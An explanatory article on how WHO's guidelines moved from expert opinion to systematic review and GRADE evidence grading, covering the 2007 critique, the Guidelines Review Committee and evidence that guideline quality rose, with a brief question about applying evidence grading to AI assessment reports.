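# How WHO moved its guidelines from expert opinion to systematic review and evidence grading, and whether AI assessments should follow

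## What is a WHO guideline, and what does it mean to grade evidence?

The World Health Organization (WHO) is the United Nations agency for health. WHO's evaluation office considers setting norms core to the agency's mandate, and WHO does much of that work through guidelines, which are documents that recommend how to treat a disease, whom to vaccinate or which bed nets a malaria programme should buy. *The use of evidence in WHO recommendations* (Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim, 2007) found that in the mid-2000s those recommendations rested largely on expert opinion. WHO has since required its guideline writers to search systematically for the evidence behind a recommendation and to grade how trustworthy it is. Expert bodies now write reports on artificial intelligence (AI) for governments, and it is an open question whether they should grade their evidence the same way.

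### Advice without legal force

In its handbook for guideline writers, WHO (2014) defines a guideline as any document it develops that contains recommendations for clinical practice or public health policy. Under WHO's internal rules, a "consensus statement" or "best practice algorithm" that contains or implies recommendations is also a guideline, so a department cannot avoid the requirements by renaming its document. Readers range from health ministers and programme managers to nurses, patients and the general public. WHO usually starts work on a guideline when member states, its own country offices or outside experts ask for help choosing between options.

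WHO has planned nearly 70 guidelines for 2026 and 2027, on subjects as varied as Ebola vaccination, loneliness, endometriosis and the fortification of milk. Estimates of its past output differ widely. *Health promoter, advocate, legitimiser* (Wang, Grundy and colleagues, 2019) gives a total of more than 250 guidelines since 2008, while *Going into the black box* (Ingold, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) gives over 290 for 2020 and 2021 alone. The COVID-19 pandemic produced a burst of guidance, but the gap is so wide that the two teams were probably counting different things.

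WHO can make binding law, such as the International Health Regulations, which oblige countries to report certain outbreaks. Its guidelines are not binding. Each health ministry decides whether to follow them, and many do. In 2013 WHO advised countries to start HIV treatment earlier, once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen to 500 per cubic millimetre. *When will sub-Saharan Africa adopt HIV treatment for all?* traces what 33 countries did next. None had adopted that threshold before WHO recommended it. Afterwards, 22 adopted it, in ten months on average, and 11 had still not done so by the time of the study. This order of events is consistent with the guideline causing the change but does not prove it, since ministries could read the same studies that WHO read.

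Wang and colleagues offer an explanation based on interviews with 18 people who worked on WHO guidelines or helped countries to use them. The interviewees reported that ministries used guidelines to justify policy changes and win over opponents, but also as a reason to wait. A headquarters employee quoted in *Health promoter, advocate, legitimiser* summed up the ministries' attitude as "we're not going to do anything unless WHO says". Wang and colleagues concluded that a guideline's existence and credibility influenced policy more than its content did. The interviewees came from WHO's headquarters, regional and country offices, so the findings reflect how the agency's own people see its influence, and ministry officials might have described it differently.

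Money also affects whether countries adopt WHO's advice. Within about a year of its 2013 advice on HIV treatment for pregnant women, 21 of 22 priority countries had adopted it, according to *UNICEF's contribution to the adoption and implementation of option B+*. A review of 70 countries in 2012 had found that fewer than half had adopted the previous version, from 2010. Neither version was binding, but the newer one came with considerable help from outside partners, at least in countries such as Zimbabwe. Even after a country changes its policy, it may not fully carry it out. All 17 countries covered by *An analysis of country adoption and implementation of the 2012 WHO recommendations*, on preventing malaria in pregnancy, changed their policy, but only seven met all four of the paper's criteria for adoption and implementation.

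A ministry that follows WHO in this way is relying on WHO's credibility, often without checking the studies itself. The handbook attributes that credibility to "rigorous adherence to the systematic use of evidence".

### Do bed nets save children's lives?

Malaria mosquitoes bite mostly at night, and a bed net treated with insecticide blocks and kills them. To find out whether such nets save children's lives, reviewers first write a PICO question, which specifies a population (young children in places with malaria), an intervention (a treated net), a comparator (no net) and an outcome (death from any cause). Changing any part changes the question. For example, a treated net may prevent many deaths compared with no net, but few compared with another type of net.

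In a randomized trial, chance decides who receives the intervention. Researchers testing nets have typically chosen villages or similar clusters at random to receive them, then compared deaths there with deaths in the rest. Because the choice is random, any difference between the two groups in wealth, distance from a clinic, or things nobody thought to measure is due to luck. If clearly fewer children die in the villages with nets, the nets are the likely reason.

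In an observational study, researchers record what people do without intervening. In *Net Benefits*, Lim, Fullman and colleagues (2011) used 29 household surveys from 22 African countries to compare the survival of children in homes with and without a treated net. Families with nets may differ from families without them in other ways that affect survival. Where malaria was most intense, the odds of carrying the parasite were about a third as high for children in the richest fifth of households as for those in the poorest fifth, even after the analysis adjusted for nets. If richer families also own more nets, a simple comparison would mistake the effect of wealth for an effect of nets, a problem called confounding. Lim and colleagues adjusted for wealth, the mother's education, season, local vaccination coverage and many other factors, and found 23% fewer child deaths in households with a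 net. They could not adjust for factors the surveys did not record.

The 95% confidence interval for that 23% was 13% to 31%. A confidence interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, allowing for chance. If researchers repeated a sound study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The interval accounts only for chance, so a badly designed study of a million people can produce a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

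Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Confounding and faulty memory are two sources of bias. Because Lim and colleagues relied on mothers' accounts of births and deaths over three years, they repeated the analysis using only the most recent year, and the estimate hardly changed. Trials can also be biased. Parents know whether their family was given a net, which could affect what they report about a child's fevers, though it is less likely to affect a report of a death.

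Even a good study can mislead, and an author who picks among studies can mislead more. In a systematic review, researchers guard against this by finding, selecting and appraising all the studies on a question, using methods they have stated in advance. *Insecticide‐treated nets for preventing malaria* (Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler, 2018) is one such review, prepared for Cochrane, an international network that produces them. It includes 23 trials, run between 1987 and 2001, with more than 275,000 participants.

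Many reviews include a meta-analysis, a calculation that combines the results of several studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Pryce and colleagues combined five trials comparing nets with no nets, with 200,833 participants in total, and found a rate ratio of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.89). This means the death rate was 17% lower among children with nets than among children without them. Nets saved 5.6 lives each year for every 1,000 children protected.

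Only five of the 29 household surveys found a statistically significant fall in deaths on their own, and the interval for Madagascar in 2008 ran from 2% to 50%. Pooling the surveys gave a far narrower interval.

The trials and the surveys roughly agree. Trials protect better against confounding, while surveys show what happens after the researchers leave, when nets tear and families hang them badly. Eisele and Steketee (2011), in *African Malaria Control Programs Deliver ITNs*, read the survey results as a sign that ordinary programmes had achieved what the trials predicted.

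### How sure are we, and what should be done?

Before setting a policy, a health ministry needs to know not just the 17% figure but also what nets cost, what else the money could buy and whether people will sleep under them. For the basic treated net, the answers all favour using it, and WHO gives it a strong recommendation based on high-certainty evidence. Certainty here means how confident one can be that the estimated effect is close to the truth. A recommendation is strong when the good effects of following it clearly outweigh the bad ones, and conditional when the balance is less clear.

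The strength of a recommendation is separate from the strength of the evidence behind it, even when both are strong. WHO's recommendations on newer mosquito nets show the difference. Mosquitoes in many areas now resist pyrethroids, the insecticides on older nets, so manufacturers have also added piperonyl butoxide (PBO), which makes pyrethroids more potent; chlorfenapyr, a second insecticide; or pyriproxyfen, which disrupts the insects' growth and reproduction. WHO (2023) issued four recommendations on these nets on a single day and rated the evidence behind all four as moderate.

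| Net | Compared with | Certainty | Recommendation | Panel's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorfenapyr | Pyrethroid only | Moderate | Strong, in favour | Should kill more resistant mosquitoes |
| Chlorfenapyr | PBO | Moderate | Conditional, in favour | Balance of effects probably better, but only one African trial |
| Pyriproxyfen | Pyrethroid only | Moderate | Conditional, in favour | Poor value for money; the extra cost could reduce coverage |
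| Pyriproxyfen | PBO | Moderate | Conditional, against | PBO nets have the better balance of effects and are more cost-effective |

The four recommendations differ in strength even though the certainty of the evidence is the same. For pyriproxyfen nets, much of the difference was due to price. A programme with a fixed budget can buy fewer nets if each one is more expensive, which leaves some children without one. Another trial of how well the nets work would not solve that problem, though a lower price might.

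A panel can also make a strong recommendation from weak evidence. Azithromycin is an antibiotic, and in a trial in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania, giving it to all young children, sick or well, cut deaths under the age of five by 13.5%. WHO (2020) convened a panel to decide whether poorer countries should do this routinely. The panel had three trials, too different in design for simple pooling, and signs that bacteria in treated children were becoming resistant to this family of antibiotics. It rated the evidence as low quality and used it to make two recommendations in opposite directions. It strongly recommended against giving the drug universally. It also made a conditional recommendation that countries in sub-Saharan Africa consider the drug for infants aged 1 to 11 months where child mortality is very high, provided they monitor resistance. The trials that had found fewer deaths all took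 place in such settings, where the drug could save more lives to weigh against the risk of resistance. WHO plans a new guideline on the subject for the end of 2026.

"How sure are we of the effect?" is a question about the world that better studies can answer. "What should be done?" depends on that answer, but also on costs, alternatives and what people value. Ingold and colleagues observed a WHO panel working on HIV testing, and one participant told them that two panels could look at the same evidence and make different recommendations. This can happen even if neither panel has misread the studies, so readers need to see the reasons for a recommendation as well as the recommendation itself.

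### From ranking studies to grading evidence

Early grading schemes tended to combine the quality of the evidence and the strength of the advice in a single grade. In 1979 the Canadian Task Force on the Periodic Health Examination, a group that reviewed what doctors should check for in healthy people, published one of the first formal hierarchies of evidence. The hierarchy put randomized trials at the top, observational comparisons below them, and the opinions of respected authorities at the bottom. The Task Force also gave each preventive measure a letter from A to E, which expressed how good the evidence was for including the measure in a check-up or leaving it out.

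Such hierarchies spread in the 1990s with evidence-based medicine, a movement that Gordon Guyatt, David Sackett and others at McMaster University in Canada did much to launch. They urged doctors to rely less on intuition, habit and reasoning from physiology, and more on systematic clinical research. Medical bodies drew up their own hierarchies, and the same letter grade could mean different things in different guidelines.

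Since 2007, WHO has used a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers first rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low, starting from the design of the studies and adjusting for their strengths and flaws. A panel then decides separately whether its recommendation is strong or conditional. WHO has the panel weigh the certainty of the evidence together with benefits and harms, people's values and the resources required.

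Governments face the same two questions when they read an AI assessment, a report in which an expert body sums up what is known about AI capabilities and risks. The International AI Safety Report is one example. These reports draw on preprints, expert judgement and system cards, in which developers describe tests of their own models. An official who reads that a model could help someone build a weapon needs to know how solid the finding is and must decide what to do about it. If the harm would be grave enough, even weak evidence may be reason to act.

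## What did the 2007 critique find, and how did WHO respond?

For its first half-century, WHO mostly made recommendations by bringing experts together. The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, adopted regulations for expert panels and committees in 1951, replaced them in 1982 and has amended the new version several times since. The *Regulations for Expert Advisory Panels and Committees* mainly cover who the experts are and how they meet. The Director-General appoints experts to standing panels and picks members from these for each committee meeting, aiming for a balance of regions, genders, disciplines and schools of thought. The regulations contain no instructions on how to search for studies or judge their quality.

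The committees normally meet in private. They do not vote on scientific questions, and members who disagree can put their reasons in the report. A committee must finish and approve its report before the meeting closes, which leaves no time to send a draft out for review. After that, any change in wording needs the committee's agreement, unless the Director-General thinks a statement could harm the interests of WHO or a member state. The chairman may then delete it without telling the other members, but there is no comparable procedure for a statement that the evidence contradicts.

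A dispute over blood pressure guidelines pushed WHO to write standards for evidence. WHO and the International Society of Hypertension had published the guidelines jointly in 1999. Imaging Technology News (2007) reports that critics attacked them for, among other things, recommending expensive drugs over cheaper ones without proof of any benefit. Others objected to how the guidelines defined normal blood pressure. *WHO, guidelines and evidence* (Hill, 2007) quotes their estimate that the definition would class some 45% of people of all ages, and nearly 60% of the elderly, as having high blood pressure. In 2000 WHO decided to document the evidence behind all its future guidelines, using a defined method.

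That method became the "Guidelines for WHO Guidelines". *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Schünemann, Fretheim and Oxman, 2006) reports that one member of a working group from several parts of WHO drafted the document, the group revised it, and WHO's cabinet approved it before it went out across the organization in 2003. It included a checklist of 24 questions, such as whether guideline developers had searched systematically for evidence, graded it, and labelled any recommendation without evidence behind it as "expert opinion". The developers filled in the checklist themselves, and WHO had no mechanism for verifying their answers.

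The 2003 document also gave many topics only a single sentence. Schünemann and colleagues listed 19 components that such a document needs and found five missing, including how to choose the outcomes that matter, how to define the question and which kinds of study can answer it. The document suggested external review of drafts, but the older regulations still required an expert committee to approve its report before its meeting ended.

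### What WHO's directors described

Between September 2003 and February 2004, Oxman and colleagues interviewed department directors at WHO's headquarters, or their delegates where directors were unavailable. The interviews began six months after the date on the new rules. The team held 23 interviews with 29 people from 21 departments. Five departments made no formal recommendations, so the analysis covers 17 interviews with 21 people in 16 departments. Each interview lasted an hour at most and dealt mainly with how the department had produced one or two guidelines, which the director had chosen as examples.

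By the directors' estimates, the 16 departments published about 180 reports containing recommendations each year, with individual departments publishing between one and 45. Many directors struggled to give a number because recommendations appeared in so many formats. The subjects included medical treatment, bed nets, tobacco laws and bioterrorism.

Nearly every department had convened an expert committee or meeting. Only a few directors mentioned commissioning systematic reviews for the experts. Many relied instead on background papers, some of which the experts had written themselves, each using their own approach. Other directors left the use of evidence to the experts, or felt that evidence about effects was irrelevant to some of their recommendations. One director reported grading the quality of the evidence, and none reported giving the experts a short summary of the main benefits, harms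 and costs of each option.

All the directors could name benefits of following their recommendations, but far fewer could name a possible harm. Several believed there were none. One said, "No harms are likely, since the recommendations were made by the top experts." Another said the discussion had dealt with harms only implicitly, for fear that emphasizing the risks would make the recommendations less useful to countries campaigning for disease control programmes. A literature search might have changed the first director's mind, but it would have done little for a department that already knew of risks and preferred not to emphasize them.

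The meetings had little structure. One director said the search for consensus usually ended in the lowest common denominator or the views of one "strong" person. Panels discussed values only in general terms, and another director admitted that how a panel weighed them basically depended on who was on it.

Many directors were unhappy with this way of working. The improvement they suggested most often was in the use of evidence, and one said, "We should have conducted a literature search." Others blamed a lack of time and money. Some departments had issued their advice as a "technical consultation", a lower-status document, because it was quicker to produce and readers would expect less rigour from it. Four directors could not think of anything to improve. None had used the 2003 rules, and only two planned to.

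Oxman and colleagues also examined four WHO documents, on HIV drugs, tuberculosis, malaria drugs and the care of sick children. Three had no methods section, and the fourth's was less than a page long. None itemized its recommendations or linked them explicitly to evidence. Three cited systematic reviews, but none cited more than four.

The amount of work behind these documents varied widely. The malaria advice came from a two-day meeting in Geneva in April 2001. The HIV guideline followed a year of consultation with more than 200 people from over 60 countries, and relied on expert consensus where the evidence was inconclusive. For the guideline on sick children, researchers did six studies to fill gaps in the data, then field-tested the training course. Even so, readers of that guideline had no easy way to check what supported any particular recommendation.

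### How well the study holds up

The 2003 rules were less than a year old at the time of the interviews, so the finding that nobody had used them is weaker than it looks. One director remarked that a guideline takes at least a year to develop, and another had started work before the rules came out. Three of the four documents predate the rules, and the fourth, on tuberculosis, appeared in the same year. Their missing methods sections show how WHO worked before 2003 but are poor evidence that departments were ignoring the new standards.

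The interviews that showed WHO's reliance on expert opinion were more than three years old when *The Lancet* published the study. WHO could have changed in the meantime, but there is little sign that it had changed much. Of 62 WHO documents indexed as guidelines in 2005, only two reported a systematic review, and fewer than 40% included references. Some departments may have used systematic reviews without reporting them, but this is unlikely to explain such a low number.

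Four deliberately chosen documents cannot show how common a fault was among some 180 reports a year. The choice favoured WHO, though, because Oxman and colleagues picked guidelines on clinical treatment, where evidence of effects was most likely to exist, and guidelines central to major WHO initiatives. If these did not explain their methods, advice on promoting mental health is unlikely to have done so more often. The interviews probably favoured WHO too, since the directors chose which guidelines to discuss. The paper mostly reports their answers as "few", "many" or "a number of" directors, so it gives no usable figure for how often WHO relied on systematic reviews.

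Directors may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Oxman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, particularly for the directors who said they should have used more evidence. This bias would make WHO's staff seem keener on reform than they were, but it would not explain why so few directors said they had used systematic reviews.

The researchers had ties to WHO. Oxman sat on its Advisory Committee on Health Research and declared this. WHO was also a formal partner in the wider project that paid for the study, which the European Commission funded. WHO staff commented on the protocol and the interview questions but had no say over the analysis, and such ties would more plausibly have softened the criticism than sharpened it. The researchers' professional commitments matter more. Oxman belonged to the working group that developed GRADE, he and Fretheim worked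 for a Norwegian agency that produces systematic reviews, and both contributed to Cochrane. They were therefore likely to see greater use of systematic reviews as the answer to WHO's problems.

This gives more reason to question their remedy than their description of WHO. The interviewees checked written summaries of their interviews, and the researchers presented the findings at several forums inside WHO. These checks led to only minor corrections. Shortly before the interviews, WHO had also reviewed its guidelines in-house using AGREE, a standard instrument for appraising guidelines. WHO did not publish the results, but a WHO contact cited by Oxman and colleagues said the vast majority of guidelines failed most of the criteria. In 2012, Sinclair, Isba and colleagues interviewed senior WHO staff for *World Health Organization Guideline Development* (2013). Most of the directors among them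 said the criticism had been fair, and some added that parts of WHO had been working systematically long before 2007.

### WHO asks for advice in 2005

WHO had begun to act well before the study appeared. In May 2005 the World Health Assembly called for an assessment of WHO's work in health research. In connection with this, WHO asked its Advisory Committee on Health Research how WHO could make better use of evidence in its recommendations. The committee set up a six-member subcommittee to prepare the advice. Oxman, one of WHO's main critics, chaired it, and two of the other members, Tikki Pang and Ulysses Panisset, were WHO staff.

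The advice drew on a series of 16 reviews, published in late 2006, on subjects such as setting priorities, managing conflicts of interest, grading evidence and keeping guidelines up to date. Oxman, Fretheim and Holger Schünemann wrote 14 of them, in varying combinations. The first author of each review searched the literature and wrote a draft, and then the co-authors, the subcommittee and peer reviewers commented on it. As the three explain in their introduction to the series, these were not full systematic reviews.

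Schünemann and colleagues found little evidence on some questions, and no experiments comparing different sets of rules for guideline writers. Observational studies suggested that organizations with published manuals produced sounder guidelines, but those organizations may also be more careful in other ways. The case for changing WHO's procedures therefore rested partly on the practices of other guideline producers and on the reviewers' own reasoning.

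The introduction to the series reports that WHO's leaders had welcomed the subcommittee's preliminary advice and were already acting on some of it. *Improving the adaptability of WHO evidence-informed guidelines for nutrition actions* also dates the overhaul of WHO's methods to 2005. In March 2007, two months before the study came out, Suzanne Hill taught GRADE in detail as part of a presentation on WHO's guidelines. She worked through a question about preventing severe bleeding after childbirth, from choosing the critical outcomes to wording the recommendation.

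### The reaction in May 2007

*The Lancet* published the study online about a week before the 2007 World Health Assembly. Its editor, Richard Horton, called it "a pretty seismic event" and argued that it undermined the purpose of WHO. Oxman thought people at WHO meant well, but said readers who were not told how a guideline was developed were left with "blind trust".

Pang, by then WHO's director of research policy, accepted that the criticism had merit. He told reporters that some of his colleagues were shocked, and that "we are now going to get our act together". He is unlikely to have been shocked himself, because he had served on Oxman's subcommittee. WHO officials pointed out in their defence that good data from poorer countries were often missing and that information changes quickly during an outbreak. Pang added that some guidelines, such as recent advice on treating bird flu, had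 gone through rigorous study. The defence has some force, but a department can still search for evidence and report that it found little, and few of the directors had described doing so.

Hill and Pang published a commentary in *The Lancet* titled "Leading by example: a culture change at WHO". The French drug bulletin Prescrire, in *WHO: do as we say, not as we do* (2007), took this as an official admission of mistakes. It argued that better methods would not be enough while WHO depended so heavily on outside money, which by Prescrire's figures made up 72.4% of the agency's funding in 2006–2007. One director interviewed for the study had also said that some departments had been too close to industry, often because they lacked resources. Systematic reviews make it harder for sponsors to influence which studies a panel sees, but sponsors can still influence which guidelines WHO has the money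 to write.

In September, *The Lancet* published a letter from Elliott and Gruen (2007) and a reply from Oxman, Lavis and Fretheim (2007), both under the title of the original study.

By the end of May WHO had announced the Guidelines Review Committee (GRC). News reports from the week the study was published already mention that WHO had proposed a committee to oversee all its health guidelines. WHO had also known about the findings for some time, since the researchers had promised to share them with the agency before publishing. Scitizen's *WHO-Recommendations not Based on Best Evidence* (2007) presents the GRC as a response to the study, and Sinclair and colleagues write that public criticism prompted it. But the publicity probably turned a reform that was already under way into a public commitment that would have been embarrassing to drop. An editorial in *The Lancet* on 19 May welcomed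 the new committee but warned that the work would need considerable resources.

### Why a committee and not more rules?

WHO departments were already supposed to search for evidence systematically and grade it, but they were not following these rules. Oxman, Schünemann and Fretheim (2006), in the last of the 16 reviews, concluded that self-assessment with the 2003 checklist "has not been successful" and called for routine internal and external review of guidelines. Both kinds of review were already common elsewhere. In a survey of 152 organizations that produce guidelines or technology assessments or support health policy, 80% reported internal review and 82% review by outside experts.

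WHO's internal incentives were another reason to have someone outside each department check its work. A department that did a proper search had to find the time and money for it, often under pressure to publish quickly. If it skipped the search, the damage to credibility fell on WHO as a whole. A longer checklist would not have changed this as long as each department assessed its own work. A committee that could refuse approval gave departments a reason to do the search, because they might not be able to publish without it.

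There was a reasonable case for spending the effort on helping guideline writers instead, since refusing to approve a guideline does not teach anyone how to write a better one. Schünemann and colleagues attributed the neglect of the 2003 rules to a shortage of money, methodological skill and training, the lack of a detailed manual, a tradition of relying on expert opinion, and some staff not knowing about the rules. WHO did some of both. It produced a detailed handbook, and the 2010 edition requires GRC approval for every publication that contains WHO recommendations.

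This gave the committee power over departments that had long run their own affairs, and not all accepted it. One director asked Sinclair and colleagues whether the GRC should be able to block a document at all and whether it had the technical capacity to make that judgement.

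## How does the Guidelines Review Committee work, and did guidelines improve?

The GRC reviews the plan for a guideline before a department starts work and the finished text before WHO publishes it, and can stop the guideline at either point. According to *Common issues raised during the quality assurance process of WHO guidelines* (Porgo, Ferri and Norris, 2018), members meet once a month in private, judge only the documents a department has submitted, and decide by consensus. They can approve a document, approve it on condition that the department makes changes, or refuse it. The chair and secretariat can usually check those changes themselves, but a refused document has to go back to a full meeting.

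The Director-General appoints the committee's members to three-year terms. *Institutionalising an evidence-informed approach to guideline development* (Gopinathan and Hoffman, 2018) reports that there were about 30 members, five of them from outside WHO. The rest were staff from headquarters and the regional offices, and WHO's member states had no representatives. The committee is a check on individual departments, which assessed their own work before 2007, but it is not an outside check on WHO because most of its members are WHO employees.

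The GRC rules on a guideline's methods and leaves medical judgements to the experts. It can refuse a malaria guideline because the search for evidence was inadequate or because the panel lacks members from the affected regions, but it does not comment on the dose of a drug. The department's director also has to approve a document before the GRC sees it, and an assistant director-general or regional director has to clear the final version afterwards.

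The rules cover any document that contains recommendations. WHO's handbook exempts documents that only report facts or describe existing practice, as long as they do not advocate spending resources. It also exempts papers for WHO's governing bodies, manufacturing standards for drugs and vaccines, and manuals on how to carry out recommendations that the GRC has already approved. A department can republish approved recommendations in a new collection without another review if it leaves them unchanged.

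### From proposal to publication

In January 2025 WHO announced that it was assembling a panel to write guidelines on injectable lenacapavir, a drug that protects against HIV infection. *WHO's role in guideline development and other publications* (2025), a post on a health information forum, reproduces part of the announcement. The web page of WHO's *Guidelines Review Committee* now lists the finished guideline among those approved. The handbook sets out the steps such a guideline goes through.

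A department begins by forming a steering group of WHO staff, preferably fewer than ten. The group drafts the scope and questions, looks for existing guidelines on the subject, and proposes members for the panel. The handbook advises it to "resist the temptation to write a textbook", because reviewers almost always ask for more topics. The group then sends its plan to the GRC, which checks the scope, methods, mix of people, and feasibility.

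The panel, formally the guideline development group, usually has 10 to 20 members, including technical specialists, people who will have to apply the advice, people it will affect, and experts in assessing evidence. For lenacapavir, the panel would include people who might take the injections as well as HIV specialists. Employees of WHO and other UN agencies cannot be members. WHO covers members' expenses but does not pay them for their work. The chair must have no financial interest in the subject and should not hold strong views about the treatments under discussion.

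Every prospective panel member declares financial and other interests. The steering group decides how to manage any conflicts, with help from WHO's ethics office if necessary. In 2017 the GRC began having its secretariat review the proposed members, their declarations and the plans for managing conflicts before the panel meets. Porgo and colleagues explain that nobody can fix a badly chosen panel once it has written its recommendations.

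WHO does not accept commercial money for guidelines, but its rules on other funders are less clear. A foundation that pays for a guideline may watch the panel's meeting but not take part. When Ingold and colleagues followed the update of WHO's HIV testing guideline in 2019, donors helped to define the scope, observed the panel and commented on the draft. The researchers saw no donor try to influence the panel, although donors could talk to its members over coffee and dinner. WHO staff disagreed about whether a guideline's donors should have been there.

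The panel settles the PICO questions with the steering group's help. One for lenacapavir might be whether the injections prevent more infections than daily tablets among people at high risk of HIV. The panel also ranks the outcomes by importance, which determines what the reviewers look for. WHO then commissions an outside team to conduct or update a systematic review for each question and rate the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome.

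The panel meets once or twice to discuss the reviews and agree on recommendations, and WHO staff draft the text. An external review group reads the draft for errors, missing data and practical problems. Finally, the GRC checks that the department followed its approved plan, explained its methods and wrote recommendations that readers can act on. *World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on use of medically important antimicrobials* describes much the same sequence for advice on giving drugs to farm animals, so WHO also uses the procedure outside clinical medicine.

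These steps do not determine which guidelines WHO should write, and Ingold and colleagues found no organization-wide system for setting priorities. Donors often send requests, and the money to fulfil them, directly to departments. WHO issued more than 400 recommendations in a decade in maternal and perinatal health alone, so it is hard to keep them all up to date. Panel members said countries could not keep up with the number of guidelines, even for a single disease.

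### How often the GRC refuses a document

Porgo and colleagues examined every standard document that departments submitted for the first time between 2014 and 2017, a total of 85 proposals and 88 final guidelines.

| First decision | Proposals | Final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 44.7% | 26.1% |
| Approved with conditions | 37.6% | 42.0% |
| Refused | 17.6% | 31.8% |

All 47 proposals that did not pass outright had a problem with the people involved, such as a panel that was not diverse enough or members whose roles were unclear. In 44 of them, the PICO questions were also inadequate. All 65 final guidelines that the GRC sent back had a problem with their recommendations, and 54 did not make clear why a recommendation was strong or conditional. In 58, the search for evidence was unsuitable or poorly described. The study does not separate these two faults, so some departments may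 have searched properly but described the search poorly.

Refusal usually delayed approval. For final guidelines, the median time from the first decision to approval was one month if the GRC had set conditions and two months if it had refused. The slowest took 13 months. For proposals, the median was two months in both cases. By January 2018, 19 documents still lacked approval, and departments had submitted 14 of them only once. Some may have been abandoned, but most dated from 2017 and may have needed more time.

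The GRC turned down almost a third of finished guidelines, so its review was more than a formality. But the refusals also show that, seven to ten years after the reform, many departments were finishing guidelines that did not meet WHO's standards, even though the GRC had reviewed plans in advance and its secretariat offered training. Outright approvals rose from 2 of 19 final guidelines in 2014 to 9 of 21 in 2017. Porgo and colleagues tested conditional approvals and refusals separately and found no significant trend in either. The same test applied to outright approvals gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance alone would rarely produce such a rise. Departments may have improved, or the GRC may have become more lenient.

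All three researchers had ties to WHO, and Ferri and Norris worked in the GRC's secretariat. They had Porgo, the outside member of the team, extract and analyse the data. Their counts are probably reliable, but they were judging their own office when they called the GRC's processes "exemplary".

### What a guideline costs in time and money

According to the handbook, a good guideline with a narrow scope takes at least 9 to 12 months, and one with many questions and new systematic reviews can take 2 or 3 years. Interim guidelines, which cover subjects where more data are expected soon, take 6 to 9 months. These are planning figures, and nobody has published a systematic comparison of them with the time WHO's guidelines actually take. For the HIV testing update, the panel met in August 2019, the GRC approved the text in September and WHO published it in December.

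A month or two of delay at the GRC is short compared with these totals. Most of the time goes into the work the GRC requires, particularly systematic reviews, and a department that relied on expert opinion could skip much of that work.

There is even less information about money. The handbook warns that guidelines are "time-consuming and expensive" and tells departments to budget for reviews, meetings, production and translation, but its planning advice gives no prices. A staff member told Gopinathan and Hoffman that the process "costs time and money because you have to commission the systematic reviews", but gave no figure either. WHO's own spending would understate the full cost, because panel members work without pay.

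Without figures for what a guideline costs or how much good it does, it is hard to say whether WHO spends too much on preparing guidelines. An independent evaluation in 2017, which Ingold and colleagues cite, suggested moving attention and resources from writing guidelines to helping countries use them. WHO cannot easily work out how much to move without those figures.

### Ten guidelines before and ten after

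The main evidence that guidelines improved comes from Sinclair and colleagues, who scored ten that the GRC had approved and ten older ones. They used AGREE II, the revised version of the instrument WHO had applied to its own guidelines before the reform. It has 23 items in six domains, and assessors mark each item from 1 to 7. *A systematic review of clinical practice guidelines* gives the formula for turning the marks into a percentage for each domain:

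(marks obtained − lowest possible) ÷ (highest possible − lowest possible) × 100

The rigour of development domain has eight items, including how the developers searched for evidence and how they linked it to their recommendations. With two assessors, the lowest possible total is 16 and the highest is 112, so a total of 64, halfway between the two, gives 50%. AGREE II has no accepted pass mark, as *Treatment Guidelines for PTSD* notes, so it is more useful for comparing guidelines than for declaring one good.

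Sinclair and colleagues started from the 17 GRC-approved guidelines that WHO published online in 2010. They chose one at random from each of the nine departments responsible, and added a second from the HIV department because it was the only guideline about diagnosis. They paired each of these ten with a guideline on a similar subject that the same department had published between 2003 and 2008. In five pairs, the older guideline was an earlier edition of the newer one.

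| AGREE II domain | Mean before | Mean after | Range of change within pairs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 62.2% | 80.4% | −3 to +39 |
| Stakeholder involvement | 49.8% | 61.2% | −33 to +47 |
| Rigour of development | 30.7% | 68.3% | −26 to +76 |
| Clarity of presentation | 60.9% | 78.2% | −47 to +52 |
| Applicability | 49.1% | 61.6% | −22 to +65 |
| Editorial independence | 20.9% | 73.6% | −21 to +92 |

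Scores rose most in the two domains where the old guidelines had scored worst. The average mark per item for rigour rose from about 2.8 out of 7 to about 5.1. The mark for editorial independence, which covers funding and conflicts of interest, rose even more. The old guidelines were already fairly clear about their purpose and their advice, so scores in those domains had less room to rise.

The averages include seven pairs that improved substantially on almost every criterion and three that improved little or got worse. In one pair, the score for rigour fell by 26 points even though the GRC had approved the newer guideline, so approval did not guarantee better methods.

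The assessors knew which guidelines were new and may have marked them more generously. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because in most pairs the older document had almost no methods section and the newer one had a fairly complete one. A more serious limitation is that the sample included only guidelines that had passed the GRC, which left out departments that published nothing in 2010 or avoided the committee. The results therefore don't cover everything WHO was recommending at the time.

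Later scores for individual guidelines are mixed. *Comparison of national and international sedentary behaviour and physical activity guidelines* rated WHO's 2020 advice on exercise as high quality. *An Overview of Long COVID Support Services in Australia* gave a WHO guideline on long COVID 84.4% for rigour but only 29.2% for editorial independence. It faulted most of the guidelines it examined for not disclosing funding or conflicts of interest. Different assessors produced these scores, so they can't be combined with the 2010 comparison to show a trend.

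### Did the committee cause the change?

A before-and-after comparison can show that guidelines changed, but not why. Sinclair and colleagues raise three possible explanations besides the GRC. Public criticism in 2007 may have persuaded directors to work differently even without the GRC, guideline methodologists were becoming more common on WHO's panels, and standards may have been rising gradually anyway. These explanations are hard to separate from the GRC's influence, because a department that hires a methodologist to get its guideline approved is responding to the GRC.

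The team also scored three recent documents that had not gone through the GRC. Two had bypassed it and one had a formal waiver. All three scored about the same as the old guidelines, although the people who wrote them also worked at WHO and had faced the same criticism. If WHO as a whole had been improving without the GRC, these documents should have improved too. But there were only three, and departments that avoid a methods committee may be the ones least interested in methods.

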